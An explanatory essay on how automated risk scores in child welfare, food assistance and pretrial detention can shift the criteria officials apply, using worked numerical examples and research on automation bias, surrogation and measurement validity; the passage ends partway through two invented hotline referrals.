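# Criteria displacement in algorithmic government: how automated scores can replace the standards officials are meant to apply

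## Legal standards, scores and the officials who apply them

Officials in many countries decide whether a person receives a benefit, waits for trial in jail, keeps home care or comes under a child-protection investigation. Legislation or agency policy sets the test for each decision. Increasingly, the official also sees a score, meaning a number, category or recommendation that a computer system has produced about the case. Agencies usually introduce scores as an aid and leave the legal test unchanged. Criteria displacement occurs when officials' reliance on the score changes which considerations settle cases, or how much weight each one carries, although nobody with authority over the test has changed it.

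### Rules, open standards and discretion

The standard for a decision is the test an official must apply under law or policy, and standards vary in how much judgement they require. Some are rules that leave little to judgement. For example, the basic federal income limit for the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) is 130 per cent of the poverty line for most households, though many states use a higher limit. Two officials with the same payslips should reach the same answer, and an auditor can check it. Other standards are open, and officials cannot apply them by arithmetic. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for support that is "reasonable and necessary", and a US federal judge may hold a defendant before trial if no conditions of release would reasonably protect the community.

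Rules are quick to apply and treat like cases alike, but they work badly in cases their drafters did not foresee. Open standards can fit an unusual case, but they take longer to apply, and two conscientious officials may disagree about the result.

Discretion is the room that law leaves an official to judge a case on its facts. Legislators leave it because they cannot list every circumstance that matters. For example, a nine-year-old left alone for an hour with a neighbour next door and a nine-year-old left alone overnight are both "unsupervised", but the two cases may call for different decisions. The law still limits the grounds on which an official may decide. A judge weighing danger to the community may consider a defendant's threats against a witness, but not the jail's running costs. An official can therefore misapply an open standard by considering the wrong factors or giving factors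 the wrong weight, even where several outcomes would have been defensible.

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky made this room for judgement the central subject of *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have more cases than time, and their supervisors cannot watch most of what they do. They cope by sorting people into rough types and rationing their attention. Lipsky argued that these habits together are the policy the public actually experiences. If screeners in one county investigate nearly every report of an unsupervised child and screeners in the next county investigate few, families in the two counties live under different policies, even though the same state statute applies to both. Anything that changes front-line habits across thousands of cases therefore changes policy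 too, without a vote and often without an announcement.

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed the handling of student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. In the older street-level agencies, an official read a paper file and used their own judgment to decide the case. In screen-level agencies, an official typed the client's details into fixed templates, and the software limited what they could do next. In system-level agencies, the software issued the decision, and the remaining staff maintained it, answered enquiries or dealt with objections. Discretion moved to the people who turned statutes into code.

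Student grants and traffic fines suit full automation because detailed rules cover nearly every case. Child protection has mostly stopped at the screen level, where a person still makes the decision with a computed result on screen. In this setting, the score can diverge from the legal standard without anyone noticing.

### How agencies compute scores and what they do with them

Governments have sought to make their decisions systematic since at least the Second World War, as Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) recount in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*. They define public-sector algorithms broadly, as technologies that use machine learning or explicitly programmed rules to inform or execute government action. Members of a task force on automated decision systems, which New York City convened in 2018, spent months unable to agree on what the term covered, including whether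 a spreadsheet could qualify. A broad definition is useful because a person's care can depend on a tool as simple as a spreadsheet.

The simpler way to produce a score is to calculate it from an assessment form. A worker asks a fixed set of questions, each answer carries points, and a table converts the total into a category, a budget or a number of hours. Suppose a home-care form gives three points for needing help to bathe, four for needing help to eat and two for living alone. Someone who meets all three conditions scores nine, which might fall in a band worth 20 hours of care a week. Somebody chose the points and bands, perhaps by agreement among specialists or from statistics on earlier cases. Anyone with the completed form and the table can redo the calculation.

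A predictive model starts from past records instead. Its developers pick an outcome that the agency has recorded, called the target variable, such as a child's removal from home within two years. They assemble old cases in which they know whether that outcome occurred, and a training algorithm searches for the combination of recorded facts that best separates the cases where it did from those where it did not. The resulting formula turns a new family's records into an estimated probability. The agency usually converts the probability into something easier to read, such as a number from 1 to 20 or a "high risk" label above some threshold. Agencies choose the threshold separately from the model, so a county that labels the top tenth of families high-risk and one that labels the top quarter can run the same model and send investigators to very different numbers of homes. Levy and colleagues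 note that such systems are harder to interpret and explain than programmed ones because nobody writes out the model's rule in advance.

American child-welfare agencies use both forms and predictive models. Many still rely on forms that take employees through a standard set of weighted questions, according to Nextgov's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), while the newer models can draw on the full administrative records in a case-management system and update as the records change. Either method can introduce bias. A form depends on what a worker asks and writes down about the family now, while a model depends largely on what government databases already hold.

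How an agency uses a score matters at least as much as how it computes it. Some agencies use scores to put cases in order. In Nevada, the software company SAS (2026) provides monthly scores that rank SNAP decisions by how likely they are to contain an error and how much money is at stake, so that staff can review the most urgent first. Ordering may be the mildest use of a score if staff eventually reach every case. If they can't, the order largely determines which cases they reach. Levy and colleagues describe a tool in Santa Clara County, California, that predicts which homeless people will cost public services the most in the coming year, with the aim of offering them permanent housing first. If there isn't enough housing for everyone on the list, people with low scores are in effect refused it.

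Other scores advise. The official sees the result, weighs it with everything else and may depart from it, a step known as an override.

In other systems, the calculation itself decides. Arkansas used an algorithm to set how much home care people on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, received. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state over it, told Axios (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026) that thousands of residents lost hours of care, and that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked. This is a litigant's account, but it suggests that machine learning is not the only kind of system that can be opaque. A calculation that anyone could redo in principle is no easier to question than a machine-learning model if nobody in the office knows how it works. If officials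 also have no power to change the result, the score is locked.

### One call to a child-protection hotline

A teacher might phone a county hotline about a pupil who has twice mentioned being alone in the house overnight. The call screener then has to decide whether the county should investigate. State law sets the standard. The wording varies, but the test is typically whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to abuse or neglect. The screener has the teacher's account to go on, which may lack detail.

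*The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter sharply critical of these tools, describes call screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When a call comes in, software generates a score from 1 to 20 and shows it to the screener who is deciding whether to open an investigation. The score is an estimate of the chance that the county will place the child in foster care within two years.

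The screener therefore has both the teacher's account, which is evidence about whether this child was left alone, and a score, which reflects what happened in the past to children whose families had similar records. Often both will support the same decision. The decision is hard when the account is alarming but the score is 3, or the account is trivial but the score is 19, because the screener then has to decide how much weight to give the score, and the statutory definition of neglect contains no guidance on that.

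If the screener opens an investigation, a caseworker visits and the agency makes further decisions, such as whether the child can safely stay at home and whether to ask a court for removal. According to the newsletter, the score then stays inside the agency, so the family does not learn that it exists and neither their lawyer nor the judge sees it.

### Where scoring is spreading in late 2026

Only a handful of US child-welfare agencies have adopted predictive models so far, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. To encourage wider adoption, the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) offered money in May 2026 to build statewide versions of tools that counties had tried (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). The agency hopes to steer low-risk families away from the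 child-welfare system and identify high-risk cases sooner.

The funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), covers tools for hotline intake, flags on high-risk cases during investigations, risk scores and forecasts of maltreatment, and the matching of children to foster homes. Agencies could score the family in the teacher's call several times between the first report and a placement. The ACF argues that many existing assessment forms predict poorly and that professional judgement used alone is prone to error, particularly in agencies with high staff turnover and large caseloads. These are real weaknesses, and critics of scoring have to address them.

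In the same notice, the agency requires grant recipients to plan how they will re-examine the weights in their models and set risk thresholds, "including opportunities for clinical overrides". It also lists staff adoption and use of predictive analytics among the programme's objectives. These aims are compatible, but a manager with a target for uptake has a reason to discourage overrides.

OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the ten recipients: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each receives roughly $600,000 for a three-year pilot expected to start on 30 September 2026, so evidence on results will not be available for some time. Some will use models to triage hotline calls, and others will work on foster placements or paperwork. Nebraska's Department of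 Health and Human Services (DHHS) will build and maintain its own statewide platform to help staff prioritise cases and decide on intervention, placement and reunification, according to its *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026). Indiana plans to train staff in responsible use alongside its new models, according to the Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026).

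Alex Adams, the ACF's assistant secretary, told StateScoop that the funded projects "focus on decision support, not decision making". He also pointed out that any state can claim federal money for half of certain costs of predictive modelling without a grant. That funding may do more to spread the tools than the ten modest pilots.

In food assistance, the pressure comes from a financial penalty. The federal government calculates a payment error rate for SNAP, which measures how far payments are above or below what households' circumstances warrant, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). From October 2027, most states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits for the first time, and each state's share will depend on its error rate, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026). The share can be 5, 10 or 15 per cent for states with error rates of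 6 per cent or more, Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The national rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025. Even Nevada, whose rate has historically been well below the average, faced a possible penalty of $52 million, according to SAS.

Several states have responded by buying or building software that looks for mistakes. Some of the tools are simple, such as a screening checklist in Kansas included in a study of SNAP risk assessment by the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency in charge of the programme. The newer systems use machine learning. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the product that Nevada uses and expects to have it fully running by early 2027. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with programmed indicators and checks cases before staff approve them. The state reported 17,500 checks in three months, which turned up $150,000 in potential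 errors, or less than $9 a case. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case that was correct, Blake adds, and without that figure nobody outside the department can tell whether the checks are worth the delay and staff time.

A Michigan spokesperson said that the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. People have reason to ask for more than that assurance, because an earlier Michigan system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. In Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the ACLU of Michigan asks for evidence that the new tool works. It asks in particular whether the tool makes mistakes on complicated applications and on those from people whose first language is not English. Marketplace, a US business news programme, described the systems that states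 are buying as untested.

Florida has set aside $4 million for a machine-learning review of eligibility decisions, but it signed its contract with the vendor only on 11 September. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) presents the effort as having apparently backfired, because the state's average error rate rose from 14.49 per cent through March to 14.61 per cent through May. Those figures predate the contract, so they don't measure the software's effect.

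These food-assistance tools estimate the chance that an official has made a mistake. Because SNAP eligibility rests largely on rules, a reviewer can usually check the payslips to see whether the official did. Nobody can check a hotline score against the facts of a case in that way. But the main error rate behind the tools covers only part of what the law requires. It leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away, an error the federal government measures separately. A state that tunes its software to lower the main rate will search hard for payments of the wrong size, but has no matching financial reason to search for eligible families it turned away.

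## What it means for a score to displace a standard

Criteria displacement occurs when officials' reliance on a score changes the grounds for deciding cases, or the weight given to each, and nobody with authority has adopted the change. The term is not established in law or public administration, where researchers study parts of the problem under other names, chiefly automation bias and surrogation.

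A score displaces a standard only if it changes the grounds on which officials decide and no body entitled to set the test chose the new grounds. Such a body could be a legislature or an agency using powers that the legislature gave it. A run of harsher decisions on the same grounds does not qualify, and neither does a change in the grounds caused by a new supervisor or a murder in the local news.

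### Two faults that produce the same decision

The following example is invented. An official has to decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. The law tells the official to weigh the risk that the defendant poses against the hardship that detention would cause, such as losing a job or leaving a child without a carer. Real statutes don't supply weights for this kind of judgement, but numbers make the two faults easier to tell apart. The official rates risk and hardship from 0 to 10 and detains the defendant if

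risk − 0.8 × hardship > 2

This defendant rates 6 on both. The sum is 6 − 4.8 = 1.2, so the official releases the defendant.

Now suppose the official also sees a risk score, and the score is wrong because a clerk has attached another man's convictions to the defendant's record. Papers in the file show the mistake, but the official trusts the score and raises the risk estimate to 8. The sum becomes 8 − 4.8 = 3.2, and the official detains the defendant. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output as correct and to miss or discount evidence against it. The official still gives hardship its full weight but has a false belief about the risk.

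Suppose instead that the score is accurate and the risk stays at 6. The screen shows a figure for risk but none for hardship, and after some months the official gives hardship less thought. Its weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The sum is now 6 − 3 = 3, and the official again detains the defendant. Every belief the official holds about the defendant is true. The fault is criteria displacement, because hardship now counts for less although nobody with authority decided that it should.

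| What happened | Risk, as the official sees it | Weight on hardship | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official sees no score | 6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Release |
| The official accepts a wrong score | 8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | Detain |
| The official gives hardship less weight | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | Detain |

The two faults need different remedies. Correcting the database would free the defendant whose record was wrong, but neither that nor a more accurate score would help the defendant whose hardship the official had discounted.

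They also fall on different people. A clerical error can affect anyone, but a lower weight on hardship most affects the defendants who would suffer most from detention. If a defendant would suffer no hardship, the official detains them above a risk of 2 under either weight. For a defendant with a hardship of 6, the lower weight reduces that threshold from 6.8 to 5, and for one with a hardship of 10, it reduces it from 10 to 7.

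Nobody could tell from a single detention which fault had occurred, and both could occur at once. An investigator would need to compare decisions made with and without the score, in cases where risk is similar and correctly estimated but hardship differs. If hardship affects the decisions less when officials see the score, then the score has reduced the weight they give to hardship.

Research on automation bias distinguishes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). A hotline screener who drops an alarming report because the family's score is 3 may be making an error of omission, and one who opens an investigation into a trivial report because the score is 19 may be making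 an error of commission. But either screener might instead have understood the score perfectly well and come to treat predicted foster placement as what matters, which would be displacement. The case file could look exactly the same whether the screener made an automation bias error or displaced the standard.

### How displacement differs from related ideas

The American sociologist Robert Merton described the displacement of goals in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An organisation writes rules to serve some purpose and trains its staff to follow them strictly. In time the staff treat obedience as the purpose, and they follow a rule even when doing so defeats the reason for having it. For example, a clerk might reject a homeless person's application because the address box is empty. That clerk applies the official rule too rigidly, whereas an official whose criteria have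 shifted has departed from the official test, often while believing that they still apply it. Both can happen in an office where staff come to regard agreement with the score as good work in itself.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, quoted on the website The Inexact Sciences: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, which the American social scientist Donald Campbell set out in the same decade, is about social indicators such as test results and crime figures. It holds that the more an organisation relies on an indicator for decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant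 to monitor.

Both laws mainly concern those with a stake in the number, such as a state that faces a federal penalty for its food-assistance error rate. Criteria displacement can happen without such a stake. An official may come to give less weight to hardship even if the defendant doesn't know the score exists, the official gains nothing from a high or low score, and the score remains as accurate as before.

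Officials can also corrupt a score to protect the standard. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites research by Raso (2017) on front-line officials who manipulate a system's inputs to get a result they consider just. The score then becomes a worse measure, much as Campbell would have predicted, but the official's own interpretation of the standard still decides the case.

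Surrogation, a term from accounting research, is closer to displacement. Companies turn a strategy into performance measures, and *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) describes how managers may then act as though the measures were the strategy. A manager told to keep customers satisfied may start to treat the survey result as satisfaction itself. The paper explains this through attribute substitution, in which someone facing a hard question answers an easier one without noticing. In the same way, an official might answer "is the number high?" instead of "does this person's danger to the community justify detention?"

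In experiments, Choi and colleagues tested whether pay makes surrogation worse by comparing managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim with managers whose pay depended on several. Those paid on the single measure were more likely to treat it as the aim. Officials are rarely paid according to the scores they see, so this result alone is weak evidence about them. *Surrogation Fundamentals* (Black, Meservy, Tayler and Williams, 2021) is closer to their situation, because it reported that surrogation can occur when managers merely see a measure, with no pay attached. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers who had helped to select a strategy surrogated less, so involvement in choosing the aim seems to protect against surrogation. All of these studies concern business strategy, and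 a legal standard differs from a strategy in that an official may not trade it away.

Surrogation is also a confusion in someone's mind, whereas displacement is a change in what decides cases. An official who knows that a risk score is not the same as the risk itself, but follows it to avoid blame, displaces the standard without surrogating. Another official might mistake the score for the risk and still subtract the full 0.8 for hardship, which would be surrogation with no change in the weights.

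Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for a different pattern, selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their first study, participants were shown a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm, so the researchers found no automation bias. A second study replicated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow the advice when it predicted low performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice.

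An official who behaved like this would be deciding cases by ethnicity, an unauthorised criterion. Whether this counts as criteria displacement depends on the cause. Participants did the same with a human expert's advice, so the prejudice evidently doesn't depend on a score, and an agency that withdrew the score might find the same bias in how staff treated a colleague's opinion. Displacement in the invented example works differently, because the official discounts everyone's hardship at the same rate.

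Displacement differs from an open change of policy. If a legislature amended the law so that hardship counted for 0.5, officials would detain the same people as in the example, but voters could object to the amendment and judges could read it. The difference is less clear when governments buy software. Mulligan and Bamberger, in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that the machine-learning systems governments buy often replace the discretion of policymakers and front-line staff with an opaque logic. Someone signed the contract, but a purchasing officer usually has no power to rewrite a legal test and may not know that the software does so.

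Organ transplants are a harder example. Narayanan argues that allocating organs by algorithm has put utilitarian aims, such as saving the most lives, ahead of other values, such as what particular patients deserve. He describes this as a massive shift in medical ethics that happened without much public awareness or debate. Health authorities can have full power to choose an allocation system, so a critic cannot simply say that nobody authorised the result. Whether they also adopted the system's criteria depends largely on whether they understood that they were choosing between these values. Officials who understood this made policy, though perhaps with too little public debate, while officials who thought they were only approving a better prediction authorised the software without adopting its criteria.

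### The argument and its objections

The case that scores can displace standards consists of three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law fixes the criteria for a decision or entrusts an official with weighing them.
2. A score covers only some of those criteria.
3. When officials rely on the score, the criteria it covers become decisive in more cases.
4. Some cases therefore turn on criteria, or on weights, that nobody authorised.

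According to Bell (2021), US administrative law reflects the principle that agencies should judge people individually and by announced criteria. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, write that agencies are usually given power because a complicated world requires expertise and discretion that legislatures lack. They add that officials increasingly admit, sometimes in open court, that they have neither. An agency that lacks both has lost much of the justification for making the decision.

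A sceptic can reply that open standards are too vague to be displaced. A phrase like "danger to the community" doesn't set a numerical weight, so an official who uses 0.5 instead of 0.8 hasn't violated it. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave this reply a deeper basis in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), on which Narayanan draws. Lindblom argued that administrators cannot first rank their values and then pick the policy that serves them. They choose between concrete policies, and they learn how much, say, speed matters to them compared with accuracy only by choosing. On this view, officials had no settled weight for hardship before the score was introduced.

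When a standard allows several defensible weightings of the relevant factors, nobody can prove from one decision that the official used an unlawful one, so a claim of displacement has to rest on a shift across many cases. But even an open standard has limits. If the law requires an official to consider hardship, giving it zero weight is unlawful on any reading.

Lindblom's account also helps explain what goes wrong when officials give a factor less weight without ignoring it entirely. If officials work out what a standard means by deciding cases under it, then the law has entrusted them with that work. An official does that work by concluding, after thinking about many defendants, that hardship deserves less weight, but not by gradually giving it less weight because the screen has no box for it.

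The claim that a score covers only some criteria is easier to defend. Pretrial tools leave out much of what judges have to balance, as Green points out. Research by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), which Narayanan cites, finds that when judges override risk scores, they often do so for moral reasons that the designers did not take into account, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. Developers can object that better data will close the gap, and it may for criteria that agencies record. But more data on reoffending by young people would improve the estimate of risk without showing how much blame a nineteen-year-old deserves.

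The most difficult objection is that a score can influence a decision without replacing the standard. Evidence is supposed to influence decisions, and a score is a kind of evidence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took roughly this view in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The court allowed judges to use the score to inform certain aspects of a sentence but not to determine them. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

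Green argues that this leaves judges with conflicting guidance. There is no reason to use a score if it may only accompany sentences that judges would have reached anyway. To improve sentencing, it has to change some of those sentences.

The invented example shows a middle way between these alternatives. Suppose an accurate score reveals something the official had missed, and the official correctly raises their estimate of the defendant's risk from 6 to 7. The sum is now 7 − 4.8 = 2.2, so the official detains someone they would otherwise have released. The score changed the outcome by correcting a belief about a criterion that the law includes, and hardship kept its full weight. This influence is legitimate, so critics who treat every changed decision as displacement are wrong.

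The objection fails where the score changes how much weight officials give each consideration. Green reports that in simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions, including an experiment he ran with Yiling Chen, risk scores led people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without realising it. If that happens in real cases, a judge could sincerely say that the score had only informed the decision. The assurance in *Loomis* that the sentence would have been the same doesn't resolve this, because judges cannot directly observe how they would have weighed a case without the score.

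Software can affect how officials apply an unchanged legal test even if it produces no score. US disability examiners use a program called eCAT to work through a five-step test set by regulation. According to Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, the program doesn't change the legal standard, but it determines the order in which examiners consider evidence, the options they see at each stage and how they explain their reasoning. eCAT's prompts and fields are not a score, so their effects fall outside the definition of criteria displacement. They are still evidence against the idea that a standard is safe as long as its wording stays the same and a person makes the decision.

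One objection to this conclusion is that officials have always used rules of thumb. The street-level workers Lipsky described sorted people into rough types long before they had scores, and no legislature approved those types. A judge who detained everyone who had ever missed a court date was also using an unauthorised criterion. Bell lists inconsistent decisions and departures from policy by low-level officials among the problems that artificial intelligence could, in theory, help agencies address.

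This objection is correct about the past, and it means a score should not be compared with an imaginary official who applies the law perfectly. It is also why the definition depends on whether anyone with authority adopted the criteria. Suppose a judge gave hardship a weight of 0.2 when the law, as courts had interpreted it, called for something near 0.8. If a well-designed score with good guidance brought that judge up to 0.7, this would be a correction rather than displacement, because criteria that someone with authority had adopted would be deciding more cases.

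Despite this objection, a score may still be worse than the habits it replaces. Rules of thumb differ between officials, which is unfair in its own way, but a family that meets a prejudiced screener once may meet a sensible one the next time. A statewide score can push every screener in the same direction. Whether that is better depends on the direction, and an agency can find out only by measuring how its staff decided cases before it introduced the score.

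### Four borderline cases

When the standard is a fixed rule, a score that always agrees with it is usually harmless. Software that compares a household's income with 130 per cent of the poverty line performs the calculation the rule requires, so the only change is that a computer does the arithmetic. But a score can displace a standard even when its results are correct. Suppose a score computed entirely from postcodes had matched the right answer in every case so far. Officials who relied on it would be deciding by address, which is displacement under the definition because different considerations now decide the cases. Someone refused help this way could fairly complain that the agency had not judged them by its announced criteria, even though the refusal was correct. The agreement might also end with the next applicant, and officials who had stopped looking at anything else would have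 no means of noticing.

A score that only sets the order in which staff take cases does not displace the official standard as long as staff reach every case in time, because managers generally have authority to decide what staff do first. When places run out, as they can on Santa Clara County's housing list, the score decides the cases below the cut-off and the official standard plays no part. An agency that describes its tool as "only for prioritisation" should therefore be able to say how many cases its staff never reach.

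A legislature that enacts the score as the test displaces no standard, since it has the authority to choose the test. California nearly did this with SB 10, its money-bail reform law. Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer explain that the law would generally have required early release for low-risk defendants and permitted detention for medium-risk ones, but a referendum stopped it from taking effect. They use the points in an Ohio risk tool to show how much could depend on a category. Alex gets 2 points for being unemployed and counts as low-risk, a category that runs from 0 to 2. Barbara is also unemployed and has moved house in the past six months, which adds a point and makes her medium-risk.

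Under a law like California's, a recent move could determine whether officials must release a person or may detain them. People can reasonably think that a bad law, but the legislature passed it and voters could reject it, as they did. Displacement could still occur later if the tool's developer changed the boundary between low and medium risk, because the grounds for detention would then change without a vote. It could also occur among medium-risk defendants, whom the law would have allowed but not required judges to detain. A judge who detained all of them automatically would be treating the category as the whole test.

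A score can displace the standard even when an official overrides it. Suppose the system labels a defendant high-risk, but the official disagrees, writes that the defendant has a steady job and no recent arrests, and orders release. Both reasons are about risk. If the official has stopped thinking about hardship, its weight has fallen to zero, and the official may detain the next defendant when the original test would support release. With a risk of 4 and a hardship of 6, the original test gives 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, a clear release. Judged on risk alone, the same person is at 4, which is above the threshold of 2, and the official detains them.

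Counting overrides would not detect this displacement. Green notes that agencies and developers often cite overrides as evidence that a tool has not replaced human judgement. Under some official guidance, regulators should treat a system's decisions as fully automated if staff agree with it too often. A high override rate does show that officials are willing to disagree with the score, but it doesn't show which considerations they applied. Suppose two judges are each recorded as overriding the score to release the same nineteen-year-old defendant. One does so because the young are less culpable, a consideration the tool left out. The other does so because "the score overstates the risk", and may be considering only risk, as the tool does.

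## The gap between what a score measures and what the law asks

An official can read a score correctly, give it the weight it seems to deserve and still apply the wrong test if the score measures something other than what the law requires the official to assess. Developers largely determine what a score measures before any official sees it. They choose what the number will represent, which records to use, how to combine them and where to set the cut-offs, and any of these choices can leave out part of the legal standard.

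*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies social scientists' vocabulary for this problem to computer systems. A construct is something people want to know but cannot observe directly, such as how much care a person needs. They have to infer it from a proxy, which is something they can measure instead. Income, for example, can be a proxy for social and economic position, but it understates the position of an artist who earns little and has inherited wealth.

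A measure is reliable if it gives much the same result each time, provided the thing being measured hasn't changed. One model of teacher effectiveness gave a New York City teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, so it was probably unreliable. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to. A measure can be reliable but have poor construct validity. For example, a tape measure gives the same height every morning, but height is a poor guide to someone's health.

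### From a legal test to a number

Call screeners in Allegheny County have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. Its developers wanted to predict child maltreatment, which mostly happens in private and is not reliably recorded in any database, so they needed an outcome that the county did record. According to an April 2024 research summary from the county's Department of Human Services, the first version predicted both re-referral to child welfare and removal from home. The county later dropped re-referral because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. A neighbour with a grudge, for instance, can make several referrals. The tool now predicts only whether a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

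That was an improvement, since getting a judge's order is much harder than making a phone call. But an order isn't a direct record of danger either, because it can also depend on whether a grandmother can take the child in or whether the parents accept help. The prediction also concerns what a court may do over the next two years, while the screener has to decide whether today's report warrants an investigation.

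*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains formally why ordinary accuracy tests cannot detect this gap. Developers first pick a recorded outcome, Y, to represent the outcome that officials care about, Y* (the measurement step), and then train a model to forecast Y (the prediction step). They can test the prediction step by comparing forecasts with Y in cases they kept out of the training data, but this doesn't test how well Y represents Y*, because nobody has recorded Y*.

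A model can predict court removals perfectly and still misjudge which children are in danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 referred children are in serious danger, and that courts remove 60 of them along with 20 children who are not in danger. The model would flag those 80 children. Its measured accuracy would be 100 per cent, but it would miss 40 of the 100 children in danger, and a quarter of the children it flagged would be safe.

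Jacobs and Wallach discuss a similar problem in US health care, citing research by Obermeyer and colleagues on models that select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The models forecast what a patient's care would cost and treated cost as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with comparable needs. Only 18 per cent of the patients one model selected were Black. Forecasting costs more accurately would not have solved this problem.

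The choice of records also leaves out information. Allegheny's developers began with nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and 800 recorded facts that screeners could have looked up at the time. Much of this information comes from public services. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Against Predictive Optimization* that it does not include therapy a family pays for through private insurance.

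The outcome data are also incomplete. Guerdan and colleagues note that agencies can observe some outcomes, such as foster placement, only in the cases they investigated. A child whose case screeners wrongly chose not to investigate may therefore appear in the data as one who never needed removing. Successful help also hides risk. A family that stayed together because a caseworker helped it can look as though it had never been in difficulty. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in a hospital model, which learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk because asthma patients had gone to intensive care and received better treatment there.

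Allegheny keeps the score from investigators and caseworkers so that it cannot sway their decisions about removal. This precaution is sensible, but the score still influences which families the county investigates, and an investigation is the usual route to a removal. Any later model trained on those cases would partly reflect the effects of the earlier one.

Other tools rely on ratings that caseworkers make themselves. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared caseworkers' ratings on a standard risk form with their notes about the same families, using a dataset of 2,000 cases from Washington State. Where the notes described an unsafe home, caseworkers had marked "no risk" on the form in 31.5 per cent of cases. Conversely, they had recorded at least moderate risk for a child's inability to protect themselves in 45 per cent of the cases whose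 notes indicated none.

Some of these differences may be innocent, for example if a caseworker wrote the notes after the family's situation had changed. But a model trained only on the form would not use the notes that explain or contradict the form. One of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating was how well the parent cooperated with the agency. That is partly a caseworker's impression, and it reflects the parent's reaction to the agency more than the child's safety.

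The training algorithm gives weight to any fact that helps predict the target, even if the law doesn't recognise that fact as a reason. If courts remove children more often from parents who have had county-funded addiction treatment, the formula may count treatment towards a high score, although no sensible definition of neglect includes seeking treatment.

The last stage is the cut-off, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the chance that a child is in danger, M the harm of dismissing a report about a child who is, and N the harm of a needless investigation. Dismissing the report has an expected harm of p × M, and investigating has an expected harm of (1 − p) × N. Investigating is the better choice when

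p > N / (M + N)

If missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, the agency should investigate when the chance of danger is above 10 per cent. If it is four times as bad, the cut-off rises to 20 per cent. Case records can help to estimate the chance of danger, but they don't show how much worse one mistake is than the other, which somebody has to decide as a matter of policy.

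A cut-off can also fail when officials use it in a new place. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some of the places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. The cut-offs there lead to too many people being detained.

### Two invented referrals

Suppose a county has a tool like Allegheny's, except that it uses only a family's past records and not what the caller alleges. (The county is hypothetical because Pennsylvania gives counties a choice about whether to investigate for only some types of report, and an alleged serious injury would usually not be one of them.) One morning, a screener there takes two calls.

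A teacher reports that seven-year-old Daniel has come to school in a dirty shirt three days in a row. The county has had eleven earlier referrals about his family. His mother has had addiction treatment, and his father has been in the county jail. Then a nurse reports that four-year-old Mia has a broken arm, and that her stepfather's story about a fall from a sofa doesn't fit the injury. Mia's family moved to the county last year and has no records there.

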